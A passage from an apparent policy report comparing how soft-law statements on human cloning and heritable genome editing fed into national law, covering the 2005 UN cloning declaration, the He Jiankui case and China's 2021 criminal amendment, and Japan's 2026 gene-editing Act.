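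A country's vote did not reliably show what its own law allowed, because a government could oppose the declaration while already meeting the strictest reading of it. Canada told the committee that it prohibited every form of cloning, but it voted against the declaration. Norway also banned both kinds of cloning and voted no because it saw no merit in a non-binding text.

Floridi's signs suggest that the 2005 declaration was unlikely to become binding. Governments set no review date and no timetable for a binding version, named no body to follow up, and did not require anyone to report.

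### National bans before and after the vote

The best source on the timing of cloning laws is UNESCO's *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning* (2008), by members of its International Bioethics Committee. An annex lists the laws of 57 jurisdictions with their dates. Of these entries, 49 are nationwide bans by statute, decree or treaty. The other eight are a draft law, laws covering only part of a country, bans that lawyers infer from a constitution or court ruling, and entries that concern only research. The 49 bans fall into the following periods.

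| Period | New bans on reproductive cloning |
|---|---|
| Up to 1996 | 5 |
| 1997–1998 | 8 |
| 1999–2000 | 6 |
| 2001–2002 | 9 |
| 2003 to 7 March 2005 | 15 |
| 8 March 2005 to September 2008 | 6 |

The dates are approximate because the annex sometimes gives a later version of an older law. UNESCO did not claim that the list was complete, and the annex also names four countries, Bulgaria, Croatia, Moldova and Romania, that had ratified the European protocol but are not among the 49, which brings the total to 53. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* puts the number with formal bans at about 46, less than a quarter of the world's countries, and a UN University report of 2007 counted more than 50.

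When the Assembly voted, 43 of the 49 bans were already in place. The pace then dropped from roughly seven a year to fewer than two, so the declaration was not followed by a surge in legislation. The drop does not show that the declaration discouraged countries from legislating, since most of those with the laboratories and the political interest had already acted.

The six later bans came from Brazil, Sweden, Chile, the Czech Republic, Portugal and Algeria. Brazil, Sweden and the Czech Republic had voted against the declaration, and Algeria had abstained. Brazil's law is dated sixteen days after the vote, and Sweden's took effect on 1 April 2005. Delegates from both countries had told the Legal Committee in February that legislation was coming. Portugal voted in favour, but it had ratified the European protocol and already had a legal duty to ban reproductive cloning. Chile, the remaining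 country, supported the declaration and banned human cloning for any purpose in September 2006, but the annex does not connect its law with the UN.

The annex sometimes records when a law borrowed from an international text. Slovakia copied the wording of the European protocol. In 2001, Buenos Aires adopted UNESCO's 1997 declaration by name as a guide for interpreting its rules on genome research, a rare case of direct adoption, though only by a city. No entry in the annex mentions the 2005 declaration.

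Some supporters moved away from the strict reading of the declaration. Australia voted for it, but in December 2006 its parliament allowed scientists to create cloned embryos under licence, while keeping a penalty of fifteen years in prison for placing one in a woman. Russia's five-year moratorium on reproductive cloning ran out in 2007, and the government had not renewed it by the time UNESCO's working group reported in 2008.

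The negotiations may have influenced national law more than the declaration they produced. At least 21 of the 49 bans date from between the Franco-German request of August 2001 and the vote of March 2005. Ministries had to prepare a national position for each round of talks, and some may have discovered gaps in their own law. But stem cell research also grew rapidly in these years, fertility doctors announced plans to clone babies, and Britain's ban, one of the 21, followed a court ruling. The dates alone do not show how much the negotiations contributed.

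### The United States

The United States pressed hardest for a total ban at the UN but did not enact one itself. Members of both parties introduced bills after Dolly, and The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* records that none became law. The House of Representatives passed a ban on all human cloning in 2001 and again in 2003. The Senate passed neither because, like the UN, it was split between members who wanted to prohibit both kinds of cloning and members who wanted to protect research.

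The President's Council on Bioethics, which Bush had set up in 2001, was also divided over research cloning. According to the Congressional Research Service (2005), its members unanimously recommended a ban on reproductive cloning in July 2002, but voted only 10 to 7 for a four-year moratorium on cloning for research. Congress could have enacted the ban on reproductive cloning alone, but opponents of research cloning would not accept that, for the reason they gave in New York.

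The Dickey Amendment, which Congress has attached to its spending bills since 1996, bars the use of federal funds to create human embryos for research or to destroy them in research. It does not apply to privately funded work, and it imposes no criminal penalty on someone who clones a child.

In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, filled part of the gap by announcing that its existing powers covered human cloning. Anyone attempting it would first need the agency's permission, which the FDA said it would refuse while safety questions remained open. Critics doubt that a statute on drugs and biological products covers a cloned embryo, and nobody has tested the FDA's claim in court.

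The enforceable bans are in state law. UNESCO's annex lists thirteen states that had explicitly prohibited reproductive cloning by 2008. Their laws differed on research. Michigan and Arkansas also banned research cloning, whereas California and New Jersey funded stem cell research. Four of the thirteen laws date from 2005 or 2006, but two of those are from Connecticut and Maryland, which also set up funds for stem cell research. This combination of a ban and research funding was not what American diplomats meant by the declaration.

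### Attempts to reopen the treaty

In 2007 the UN University, a research body within the UN system, proposed trying again. Its report recommended outlawing reproductive cloning and allowing therapeutic cloning (JURIST, *UN group calls for human cloning ban*, 2007), which was essentially the Franco-German position of 2001. It listed three options: UNESCO's bioethics committee could take up the subject, the Legal Committee could consider whether customary international law already covered it, or governments could keep talking.

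A ban on reproductive cloning could plausibly become binding through customary international law, since delegates on both sides had condemned the practice on the record and dozens of states had banned it. But in 2005 those states mostly presented their bans as national choices, not as duties under international law.

UNESCO's committee took up the subject, with the inconclusive results already described. In 2008, its first working group argued that governments would never agree while they were debating the moral status of the embryo, and that reproductive cloning should be handled separately from all other embryo research. The group proposed to define reproductive cloning by the implantation of a manipulated embryo in a womb, which would cover newer techniques as well as the one that produced Dolly.

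Governments did not want to reopen negotiations on a convention. Langlois, who attended the meetings, reports that in 2010 the American delegation was perplexed to find a convention under discussion again. The following year, the committee's outgoing chairman said he thought agreement on a ban would always be impossible because the dispute was really about the early embryo. The United States, Austria and Denmark also predicted that further efforts would fail.

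### Why there was no treaty

Many of the diplomats who lost blamed the linking of reproductive cloning with research cloning. Singapore's representative told the Legal Committee that opponents of medical research had "hijacked" a concern everyone shared, and the British delegate told the Assembly that intransigence had prevented it from adopting a convention. The voting record supports them. Every sponsor of the narrow treaty voted to postpone in 2003 rather than risk a mandate for a total ban, and research cloning was the central issue in every decisive vote.

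But "hijacked" is unfair to the other side. The American delegate said that nobody should produce a human life in order to destroy it, and a government that holds this view cannot treat research cloning as a separate issue. Those governments objected to the narrow treaty itself. Winning the vote would not have achieved much for either camp. Britain, China, Japan and South Korea could have stayed out of a total ban and continued the research it was meant to stop.

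The other explanation is that national bans had made a treaty unnecessary. The speeches of 2005 support this. One delegate after another pointed to domestic law, and even the United States called national legislation the quickest and most effective route. But it does not explain why Germany, which had punished cloning with prison since 1990, proposed a treaty in 2001. Germany presumably wanted one because its own law could not stop a doctor working abroad. About three-quarters of the world's countries still had no formal ban after the declaration, and those were the countries a treaty was supposed to reach.

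Each explanation best fits a different period. The dispute over research cloning blocked a treaty between 2002 and 2004, when dozens of governments were ready to negotiate one. National bans help explain why so few wanted to revive it after 2008, even when UNESCO's experts offered a version limited to reproductive cloning. The most influential governments had already banned reproductive cloning at home and had little to gain from repeating the argument for the sake of countries where nobody was known to be attempting it.

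## The genome-editing summits, He Jiankui and China's criminal law

Scientists rather than governments wrote the best-known soft law on heritable genome editing. In 2015 a team led by Huang Junjiu at Sun Yat-sen University in China became the first to edit human embryos in the laboratory. The team used embryos that fertility clinics had discarded and that could not have developed into babies. Zou, Li and Tao (2025) report in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* that most Western scientists nonetheless disapproved, while many Chinese ethicists defended the work as basic research. In December 2015 the national academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington to discuss which uses of the new editing tools were acceptable.

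### The 2015 statement

The three-day summit ended with a statement from the twelve members of its organising committee, who spoke only for themselves. Two of them worked at Chinese institutes. The statement, in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), said that laboratory research should go ahead, including research on embryos, as long as nobody used the edited cells to start a pregnancy. Doctors could edit a patient's ordinary body cells under the existing rules for gene therapy. For heritable editing, the committee wrote that it "would be irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use" until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed application was appropriate. Any use would also need regulatory oversight. The committee found that no proposal met these conditions, and it called for regular reviews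 of the question.

Laboratory and animal studies can supply evidence about safety. The consensus condition is much harder to apply, because the committee did not specify which society had to agree or who would decide whether it had.

The statement has some features on Floridi's checklist. It called for regular review and asked the host academies to set up a standing international forum. But it assigned nobody to monitor clinics, and it proposed no binding text, since regulation was a matter for each nation.

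A review published in 2018 compared 61 statements on heritable editing that academies, companies, governments and religious groups had issued since 2015. About 54% ruled it out for the present, and another 11% did so while expressly leaving room for it under certain conditions, so roughly two-thirds opposed it for the time being. Nine statements called for a moratorium. Thirty per cent took no clear position, and 5% were open to exploring it further. There was much less agreement on what would make it acceptable. Fifty-seven of the 61 raised safety, but only five, including the summit's own statement, called for a societal consensus, and one expressly rejected that requirement.

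### From a warning towards a pathway

Later texts increasingly discussed how clinical use might begin. In February 2017 the US academies concluded in a report that clinical trials could one day be allowed under strict oversight if, among other conditions, they aimed to prevent a serious disease and there was no reasonable alternative. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* notes that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, concluded in July 2018 that heritable editing could be ethically acceptable in some circumstances. The German Ethics Council had already written in 2017 that experts had gone from rejecting heritable editing as long as the risks were unknown to accepting it if the risks could be determined accurately.

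The second summit met in Hong Kong in November 2018, the week the world learned of the edited twins. Its organising committee again called clinical use irresponsible, but added that it was time "to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials. That passage appears in an essay by two of the organisers, Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*. In 2020 a commission with members from ten countries made 11 recommendations for managing the move to the clinic. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted".

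None of these bodies approved an actual use of heritable editing, but they were spending more effort on how it might begin than on whether it should. The parties to the Oviedo Convention held a similar review in 2020 and 2021 and left their ban unchanged, which shows that a committee can revise a statement more easily than governments can revise a treaty.

### What He Jiankui did

He Jiankui was an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen and owned or held large stakes in several biotechnology companies. According to an investigation by the authorities in Guangdong province, quoted in *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021), he began secretly putting together a team that included foreigners in June 2016. Between March 2017 and November 2018 he used forged ethical review papers to recruit eight couples in which the man had HIV. Chinese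 rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the team had healthy people take the blood tests in the men's place.

The team used CRISPR on CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, in the hope of producing children resistant to the virus. The medical case was weak because washing the father's sperm before fertilisation, which the team also did, effectively prevents transmission to the child. The consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine research. Two of the women became pregnant and gave birth to three children. Neither twin had the CCR5 deletion that the team wanted, and the procedure also caused changes elsewhere in their DNA.

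He Jiankui announced the twins on YouTube on 25 November 2018, just before he was due to speak at the Hong Kong summit. David Baltimore and Robin Lovell-Badge write that the organisers had invited him without knowing about the experiment. The organisers still let him speak, to about 400 participants and nearly 100 journalists. Baltimore, who chaired the committee, then called the work irresponsible and told the audience, "There has been a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community."

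According to Chen and colleagues, He Jiankui had shared his intentions with many of his peers, in China and abroad. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* adds that it remains unclear how much support individual scientists gave him. The 2015 statement included no guidance on what scientists should do, or whom they should tell, if they heard about such a plan. That omission mattered as much as the lack of a penalty, because a warning from any of his peers could have reached the authorities before the first pregnancy.

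He Jiankui put forward core ethical principles of his own and then, as *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* points out, broke some of them. The conditional wording of the international texts may have encouraged this, since a scientist can persuade himself that he has met a list of conditions. But his project failed even the more permissive list in the 2017 report, because the couples had a reasonable alternative. That report also cannot have given him the idea, because he had begun assembling his team eight months before it appeared.

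### Chinese rules without penalties

Chinese rules already prohibited what He Jiankui did. The Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) sets out the main ones. Ethics guidelines that two ministries issued in 2003 let scientists edit embryos for research, but only for 14 days, and barred them from implanting those embryos in a human or an animal. The guidelines also prohibited research on reproductive cloning, but they contained no penalties.

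The rules for fertility clinics had slightly more force. Only approved institutions could offer treatment, and the technical standards prohibited any genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction. A clinic that broke the rules could be fined up to 30,000 yuan (then about $4,300), and the staff responsible could face administrative punishment. The rules also mentioned prosecution under the Criminal Law, but that law contained no offence of creating an edited baby.

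In 2003 a conference abstract reported the first pregnancy from an embryo whose nucleus doctors had moved into another egg. According to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, the Chinese health ministry quickly responded with clinical guidelines against the technique. The guidelines also ruled out gene editing as a treatment for infertility. The ministry therefore had a rule on editing fifteen years before the He Jiankui case, but the rule was difficult to enforce because it was in guidelines.

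### The trial

On 30 December 2019 a district court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of illegal medical practice. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reported that all three had pleaded guilty. He Jiankui received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, a hundred times the maximum in the clinic rules. Zhang Renli received two years in prison, and Qin Jinzhou received a suspended sentence of eighteen months.

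The offence was defined in Article 336 of the Criminal Law, which punishes people who practise medicine without a licence. None of the three had a licence. The court also found that they had deliberately violated national regulations and medical ethics, but breaking an ethics guideline was not a crime in itself. On its face, the charge would not have applied to a licensed doctor who edited the same embryos.

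The public knows little about the court's reasoning. The trial was closed, and Lei and Qiu (2020), in *Chinese Bioethicists*, complained that the court had provided no information beyond what was in Xinhua's report, which was ambiguously worded. Others thought the prosecution had stretched the law. Cook, in *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*, cites the journalist Shao Bowen, who saw the case more as a signal of zero tolerance than as a purely legal decision.

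### The new offence

China's legislature closed the gap a year later. On 26 December 2020 its standing committee adopted a set of changes to the Criminal Law, which took effect on 1 March 2021. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国刑法修正案（十一）* (2020), or Amendment XI, adds an offence directly after Article 336. It covers anyone who implants:

- a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal;
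- a gene-edited or cloned animal embryo in a person.

If the circumstances are serious, the offender faces a fine and either up to three years in prison or a shorter form of detention. If they are especially serious, the penalty is a fine and three to seven years in prison. The text does not define either level of seriousness.

The offence begins at implantation, so scientists can still edit embryos in the laboratory, and it applies whether or not the defendant is a doctor. The legislators also tightened it during drafting. The June 2020 draft, as Morrison Foerster's *China to Criminalize Human Genetic Resources Violations* described it, covered implantation "in violation of relevant State regulations", a phrase that the final text omits. Under the draft, a ministry could arguably have legalised some uses by changing its own regulations, whereas the final version seems to leave that to the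 legislature.

The amendment also introduced a specific criminal penalty for implanting a cloned embryo. The Chinese delegation had told the UN in 2005 that its government would continue to oppose reproductive cloning. China wrote that position into its Criminal Law sixteen years later, after a scandal over genome editing prompted the amendment.

Other rules also followed the births. A clause on human gene and embryo research appeared in the draft Civil Code in April 2019. Xinhua's *China mulls regulating human gene, embryo-related studies in personality legislation* (2019) called it the first basic rule on such research in Chinese civil legislation. The final version, Article 1009, became law in May 2020 and requires such research to comply with state rules and not to endanger health or offend ethics. The Biosecurity Law of 2020 added fines and the loss of professional certificates for people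 who carry out prohibited biological research. In 2023 four government bodies widened the requirement for ethical review.

Zou and colleagues complain that several agencies still have overlapping responsibilities and that the 2001 clinic rules had not been revised in more than twenty years. Li (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, adds that prosecutors may struggle to collect evidence about such specialised experiments.

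### The moratorium, the WHO and the 2023 summit

Some scientists thought the Hong Kong committee was wrong to call for a pathway days after the news of the births. In 2019 a group writing in *Nature* called for a global moratorium on clinical heritable editing until there was an international framework. The group included Eric Lander, who had helped write the 2015 statement, and two pioneers of CRISPR, Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier. They still supported editing embryos for laboratory research and editing body cells to treat disease.

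Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Germline genome editing* that neither a moratorium nor conventional law, national or international, is likely to achieve its aim. They prefer an "informed adaptive consensus" developed by the field's scientists and clinicians and backed by existing indirect levers. He Jiankui's case supports part of their argument. He forged documents to break explicit national rules, so an international promise without a penalty would hardly have stopped him. But the case also counts against their alternative, because the scientists who knew about his plans did not stop him either, despite the 2015 consensus.

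The World Health Organization set up an 18-member advisory committee in 2018. Its 2021 report, *Human genome editing: a framework for governance*, proposed ethical principles and mechanisms for overseeing the technology worldwide. Like the summit statements, the report was advice. Governments continued to make binding rules separately. Japan, for example, moved from research guidelines to a criminal ban.

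At the third summit, held in London in March 2023, the organisers declared that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". They added that the necessary rules and safety standards were not in place and that public debate had not yet settled whether the technology should be used at all. The 2018 organisers had wanted to start defining the route to clinical trials.

Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, who think scientists should offer similar guiding principles for AI in research, know of no further attempt at heritable editing since 2018. They are reluctant to credit the summit statements for this and acknowledge that nobody can monitor the whole world. They are right to be cautious, because He Jiankui's prison sentence and the poor results of his experiment would also have discouraged imitators, and a clinic that succeeded in secret might not have announced it.

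### Did the norm or the scandal produce the law?

The timing suggests that the scandal prompted China to legislate. The Chinese Academy of Sciences co-hosted the 2015 summit, so people close to the government knew about its conclusions, but China passed no law on heritable editing in the next three years. The Civil Code clause appeared within five months of He Jiankui's announcement. Ye, in *On the Legal Interest of Illegally Implanting Gene-Edited or Cloned Embryos*, writes that the incident prompted the new offence, though the official explanation of it was very brief. The pandemic may also have contributed. The legislature adopted the amendment in 2020, and a China Daily summary on its website, *China ups IPR protection, lowers criminal liability age in new law amendment* (2020), presents the penalties as a biosecurity measure.

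A scandal can explain why a legislature acts without explaining what it writes. The content of the offence looks domestic:

| | Chinese guidelines, 2003 | Summit statement, 2015 | Criminal offence, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited human embryo in a woman | Prohibited | Irresponsible for now | Crime |
| Cloned human embryo in a woman | Prohibited | Not mentioned | Crime |
| Either kind of embryo in an animal | Prohibited | Not mentioned | Crime |
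| Animal embryo in a person | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Crime |
| Exception once editing is safe and accepted | None | Yes | None |
| Penalty | None | None | Up to seven years in prison |

He Jiankui did not clone anyone or put a human embryo in an animal, so a legislature reacting only to his case had no need to cover either. The summit statement could not have been the source of these provisions, but both acts appear in China's 2003 guidelines. No drafting record confirms that the law drew on the guidelines, but such an unusual combination is unlikely to be a coincidence. Most likely, the scandal led China to write its own soft law into its criminal law.

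The international norm may also have mattered by making the experiment recognisable as a breach. When the news broke, the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, celebrated "a historical breakthrough" in disease prevention, then deleted the item as condemnation spread. Braun and Meacham (2019), in *The trust game*, report that 122 Chinese scientists signed an open statement against the work, and that a vice-minister and He Jiankui's own university also denounced it. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge call the 2015 statement a guidepost that helped the organisers respond. On this view, critics did not first have to argue over whether He had done anything wrong, and officials could move quickly to punish him.

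This is plausible for scientists' reaction, since they judged the experiment by conditions their own academies had published. It is less convincing for the punishment, because the authorities accused him of violating Chinese laws and regulations, and the conviction depended on his lack of a medical licence. Governments can also react quickly without an international norm, as Argentina did when it banned human cloning two weeks after the news about Dolly. However, Zhou Qi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a member of the 2015 committee, called for tougher laws and penalties on the day of the verdict, so the summit may have had some influence through its participants.

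The wording of the 2015 summit statement eventually reached an official but non-binding Chinese text. In July 2024 a national ethics committee issued a guideline on genome editing research, which the Ministry of Science and Technology published in full as *人类基因组编辑研究伦理指引*. *Ethical guideline issued for genome editing* (Wang, 2024) translates its central sentence as declaring clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not permitted". The committee would consider such research only after scientists had resolved safety and efficacy and there was broad societal consensus, the two conditions set in 2015. It also listed six concerns, including the difficulty of removing an edited gene from the population, that closely match the six in the summit statement. The guideline's references include the WHO framework, the US academies' 2017 report and the criminal amendment, but not the summit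 statement. The guideline allows for clinical research once its conditions are met, while the Criminal Law makes no such exception for implanting an edited embryo.

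## Japan's move from research guidelines to a criminal ban

Japan took more than five years longer than China to make implanting an edited embryo a crime. Its public record is much fuller, with committee drafts, minutes and the final statute, so we can trace most of the new law to its sources. Much of it came from an older Japanese law on cloning.

### The cloning law of 2000

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the Act on Regulation of Human Cloning Techniques at the end of November 2000, three years and nine months after the news about Dolly. The Act forbids placing a cloned human embryo in the womb of a woman or an animal. The ban also covers three kinds of embryo that mix human and animal material. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison, a fine of 10 million yen, or both.

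The Diet regulated laboratory research more flexibly. Researchers who want to work with these kinds of embryos must follow an official guideline, notify the government and wait 60 days before starting. Ministers can amend the guideline without a new law.

The Act did not cover gene editing of ordinary fertilised embryos. When CRISPR made such editing practical, Japan regulated it through guidelines that had no basis in statute.

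### Guidelines without penalties

In April 2016, four months after the Washington summit, a government bioethics panel concluded that implanting an edited embryo was unacceptable for the time being. In 2019, two sets of guidelines applied this position to research. The health ministry's guidelines on gene therapy ruled out clinical studies that altered embryos or reproductive cells. Joint guidelines from the health and science ministries governed laboratory work on embryos donated by patients. Researchers who broke the rule against implantation faced no penalty, as Kyodo News noted in *Japan eyes legal ban, penalties on implanting gene-edited human embryos* (2025).

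The larger gap was in private medicine. A doctor who edited an embryo as a treatment was not doing research, so the guidelines did not apply. The Japan Society of Obstetrics and Gynecology told its members not to manipulate genes during fertility treatment, but it has no authority over anyone else. In *議論の整理* ("Summary of Discussions", 2025), a joint panel of government advisers expected researchers to pay some attention to the guidelines, because a breach would damage them publicly, but it found no effective rule for treatment as a whole. The panel thought a clinic might well offer embryo editing, because Japan has a large fertility industry and the technique is fairly easy.

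### Seven years to a bill

The government's science council reacted quickly to the births in China, asking ministries in June 2019 to consider a legal framework. The health ministry set up a committee that August. After five meetings, the committee concluded in a January 2020 report, less than fourteen months after He Jiankui's announcement, that Japan needed a law. The Diet did not pass one for another six and a half years.

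Others were also pressing for legislation. In 2020 the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, drafted a recommendation on how the law should regulate clinical editing of embryos. When an upper house committee considered a bill that November on the parentage of children born through assisted reproduction, it attached a resolution telling the government to look into rules on altering embryos' genes. The health ministry's committee reaffirmed its conclusion in March 2022.

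Jiji Press reported in *Japan Eyes Ban on Gene-Edited Babies* (2025) that the government had not legislated because nobody was using genome editing clinically. Since the birth of edited twins had started the discussion, officials presumably meant that no clinic in Japan was offering genome editing. Jiji added that they reopened the question because scientists were making progress in producing reproductive cells from stem cells.

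Divided responsibilities probably contributed to the delay. According to a health ministry summary of November 2024, a ban on clinical use had to be consistent with the guidelines on basic research, which involved other parts of government. Four committees under two ministries and the Children and Families Agency therefore considered the subject that autumn, and agreed on a ban with penalties and on a notification system modelled on the cloning law. The existing guidelines may also have made it easier to wait, because officials could point out that the rules already barred research projects from implanting edited embryos. If so, soft law delayed hard law, though the record contains no direct evidence of this.

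The four committees met as one panel on 4 December 2025. The minutes, published as the health ministry's *ゲノム編集技術等を用いたヒト受精胚等の取扱い等に関する合同会議（第1回）議事録* (2025), show little disagreement about the need for a law. The stem cell researcher Hidenori Akutsu said a law was urgent because the Chinese case had shown the world how to create genome-edited babies, and Japan had nothing in place to prevent it. The panel completed its report six days later.

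The Cabinet approved a bill on 10 April 2026, according to Asia News Network's *Genome-editing of babies to be banned in Japan under government-proposed bill* (2026). The lower house passed it on 16 June and the upper house on 17 July. The bill followed years of committee work but passed just over three months after Cabinet approval.

### What the law forbids

The ministries' notice of promulgation (2026) reproduces the text of the new law, Act No. 70 of 2026. Article 3 forbids anyone to implant any of the following in a person or an animal:

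- an edited human embryo;
- edited human sperm or eggs, including the cells that develop into them;
- an embryo produced from edited sperm or eggs.

The drafters defined the place of implantation as the internal reproductive organs, so a doctor could not avoid the ban by inseminating a woman with edited sperm. The law defines "animal" as any mammal other than a human. It also covers embryos made with eggs or sperm derived from stem cells, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. The Act of 2000 still governs cloned embryos.

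| Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Implanting any of the above in a person or an animal | 10 years in prison, a fine of 10 million yen, or both |
| Creating, acquiring or using them without notification or after a false one; disobeying a ministerial order | 1 year in prison or a fine of 1 million yen |
| Starting before the waiting period ends | 6 months in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen |

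The main offence takes effect on 24 July 2027, one year after promulgation. Until then, a private clinic that implanted an edited embryo would not commit this offence.

Basic research stays lawful. A laboratory must send the government a plan that describes the embryos or cells, how many it will use, how it will edit them and for what purpose. It must then wait 60 days, unless ministers shorten the period. Ministers can order changes or stop the project, during the wait or after the work begins. Researchers must also keep records, report when they transfer or destroy material, protect donors' personal information and admit inspectors.

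The law requires researchers to follow a new official guideline, but breaking the guideline is not in itself a crime. Officials told the panel that ministers would first issue an order, and that a researcher would face punishment only for disobeying that order, which leaves scientists a chance to correct a mistake.

### Rewriting the guidelines

The older guidelines now overlap with the statute. On 29 October 2026 the science ministry proposed amending five of them and abolishing a sixth, with comments due by 30 November. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *ゲノム編集胚の規制法施行に向け、ヒト胚・ES細胞など5指針を改正し1指針を廃止* (2026) sets out the changes. The ministry would abolish the 2019 guideline on editing donated embryos because all the research it governed will come under the Act. Rules on making reproductive cells from stem cells will also move to the Act. The government plans to issue the revised guidelines in late March 2027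 and bring them into force with the Act that July.

Research on unedited embryos will stay under guidelines. Scientists who create embryos to study fertility treatment may not keep them for more than 14 days, implant them, or work on them in a room equipped for implantation. If they break these rules, the draft allows the government only to publish the violation. Japan has therefore turned part of its soft law into hard law and deliberately left the rest as guidelines.

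### Objections and gaps

Most of the recorded criticism was about details of the law, not the ban. The hardest question was which techniques to include. Naoaki Kuji, the panel's deputy chair, who works in assisted reproduction, worried about including epigenetic methods, which change how active a gene is without changing its DNA sequence. He argued that a law covering all of them could block useful infertility treatments whose effects would never reach a second generation. Akutsu replied that some epigenetic changes do pass between generations, and that proving such a treatment safe would be very difficult.

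The dispute changed how the report treated epigenetic alteration. The draft of 4 December placed it within the scope of the law, but the final version includes only techniques that could have harmful effects and leaves the list of those techniques for later discussion. The Act names genome editing and lets the Cabinet add other techniques by order. Officials said they also meant to cover nuclear transfer for mitochondrial disease, which Britain permits.

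The bioethicist Ayako Kamisato questioned the proposal's exception for animals. As she understood it, earlier guidelines had prohibited all implantation in animals, while the proposal allowed it where no animal or human could be born. Another member, Fujita, warned that people might take this as permission to put human embryos in an animal's womb, which international stem cell guidelines prohibit. Officials answered that some research already places immature human reproductive cells in animals. The Act keeps the exception, but only where the Cabinet's conditions rule out the formation of a placenta. The criminal law may therefore be looser on this point than the non-binding guidelines it replaces.

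Enforcement raised further problems. One member asked what the authorities could do if they discovered a secret implantation when the child was about to be born. Another asked whether a mother who had knowingly requested it would be guilty, and the official could not say. Katagiri expected patients to prepare for the procedure in Japan and have it done abroad, and suggested rules against arranging or assisting this. Article 3 covers only the implantation. Officials acknowledged that the law would apply only within Japan but hoped it would deter people by making clear that the practice was wrong.

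In the upper house committee on 16 July 2026, the Communist member Yoko Shirakawa asked the government to guarantee patients and disabled people a part in writing the new guideline. She also wanted donors to have the strongest possible right to withdraw consent after giving an embryo. Shimbun Akahata (2026), her party's newspaper, reported that the health minister promised to listen to patient groups and to protect the right of withdrawal as far as possible. Neither promise is legally binding, so the Act has already led to new soft law.

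### What persuaded the panel

The panel gave two main reasons for a ban: nobody could yet control the risks of editing, and the effects on later generations were unknown. It chose a statute because the existing rules could not reliably prevent implantation. It also said that Britain, Germany, France, the United States and China already had laws with penalties.

The report's introduction says that the birth of the edited twins in China led to the 2019 request for a legal framework. The panel later cites China's new criminal offence among the foreign laws that Japan should take into account. Another member, Kaneda, recalled that China and the United States had both relied on guidelines in 2015, whereas now almost every country in the comparison had penalties. An official conceded that Japan had become a country with weak rules. Other countries' binding laws seem to have put more pressure on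 Japan than any international declaration did.

The World Health Organization's (WHO) 2021 framework played a much smaller part. The committee papers for autumn 2024 included WHO recommendations as background reading, but the draft report of December 2025 did not mention the WHO. At the meeting, Kazuto Kato, who had served on the WHO's advisory committee, asked for the report to address international cooperation. The final report added a paragraph saying that the WHO had recommended such cooperation and that Japan should inform other countries once it had legislated. By then the panel had decided that a law was necessary.

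International ideas are easier to find in the panel's discussion of lifting the ban. The panel said that clinical use might become acceptable if scientists could assess its safety and society accepted it. These conditions resemble the two in the 2015 summit statement. The panel also described humanity's genes as a precious inheritance from the past, much as UNESCO described the genome as the heritage of humanity in its 1997 declaration. The panel cited neither text, and neither idea appears in the Act, which requires the government to review the law within five years of its taking effect.

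### Cloning and editing compared

| | Cloning | Genome editing |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Dolly, February 1997 | Edited twins, November 2018 |
| Diet passed the law | November 2000 | July 2026 |
| Time from alarm to law | 3 years 9 months | 7 years 8 months |
| In force | June 2001 | July 2027 |
| Maximum penalty for implantation | 10 years, 10 million yen, or both | The same |
| Waiting period for research | 60 days | The same |
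| Human dignity among the stated purposes | Yes | No |

The editing law took about twice as long, even though the alarm was about children already born and the Diet had a model to copy. Evidently, the size of a scandal does not reliably predict how soon a legislature will act.

The Act passes the test for uptake, but its source was domestic soft law. The Diet adopted the guidelines' rule against implantation and extended it to everyone, including private doctors. It took the penalties and much of the procedure from the cloning law, which the panel had recommended using as a reference. The official reference provisions for the bill begin with extracts from the cloning law. The change in the law's stated purpose also counts against a strong UNESCO influence, since UNESCO's rule on cloning is based on human dignity, which the 2026 purpose clause omits.

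The Act also passes the test for penalty from July 2027. Conduct is impossible to judge because no Japanese clinic is known to have implanted an edited embryo, before or after the guidelines. The evidence linking the law to the guidelines is unusually strong, since the panel justified the law as a way to make the guidelines' ban effective. But the guidelines alone had not led to a law. The government asked for a legal framework only after the births in China, and the Diet acted only after several other countries had introduced penalties.

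## Heritable editing in 106 countries, the United States and South Africa

China and Japan wrote bans on heritable editing into criminal law after gene-edited babies were born in 2018. Most countries that prohibit the practice had adopted their rules well before then, usually while regulating fertility treatment or cloning. The broadest survey, *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020), covered 106 countries. It found that 75 prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it.

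### How the survey counted

The researchers looked for any legislation, regulation, guideline, code or treaty that bears on editing human embryos, eggs, sperm or the cells that develop into them. They found 126 relevant documents in 96 countries. They then coded each country twice, once for laboratory research and once for using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. Biopolitical Times' *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a summary by one of the four researchers, gives the results for the 96:

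| Coding | Laboratory research | Starting a pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 19 | 70 |
| Prohibited with exceptions | 4 | 5 |
| Permitted | 11 | 0 |
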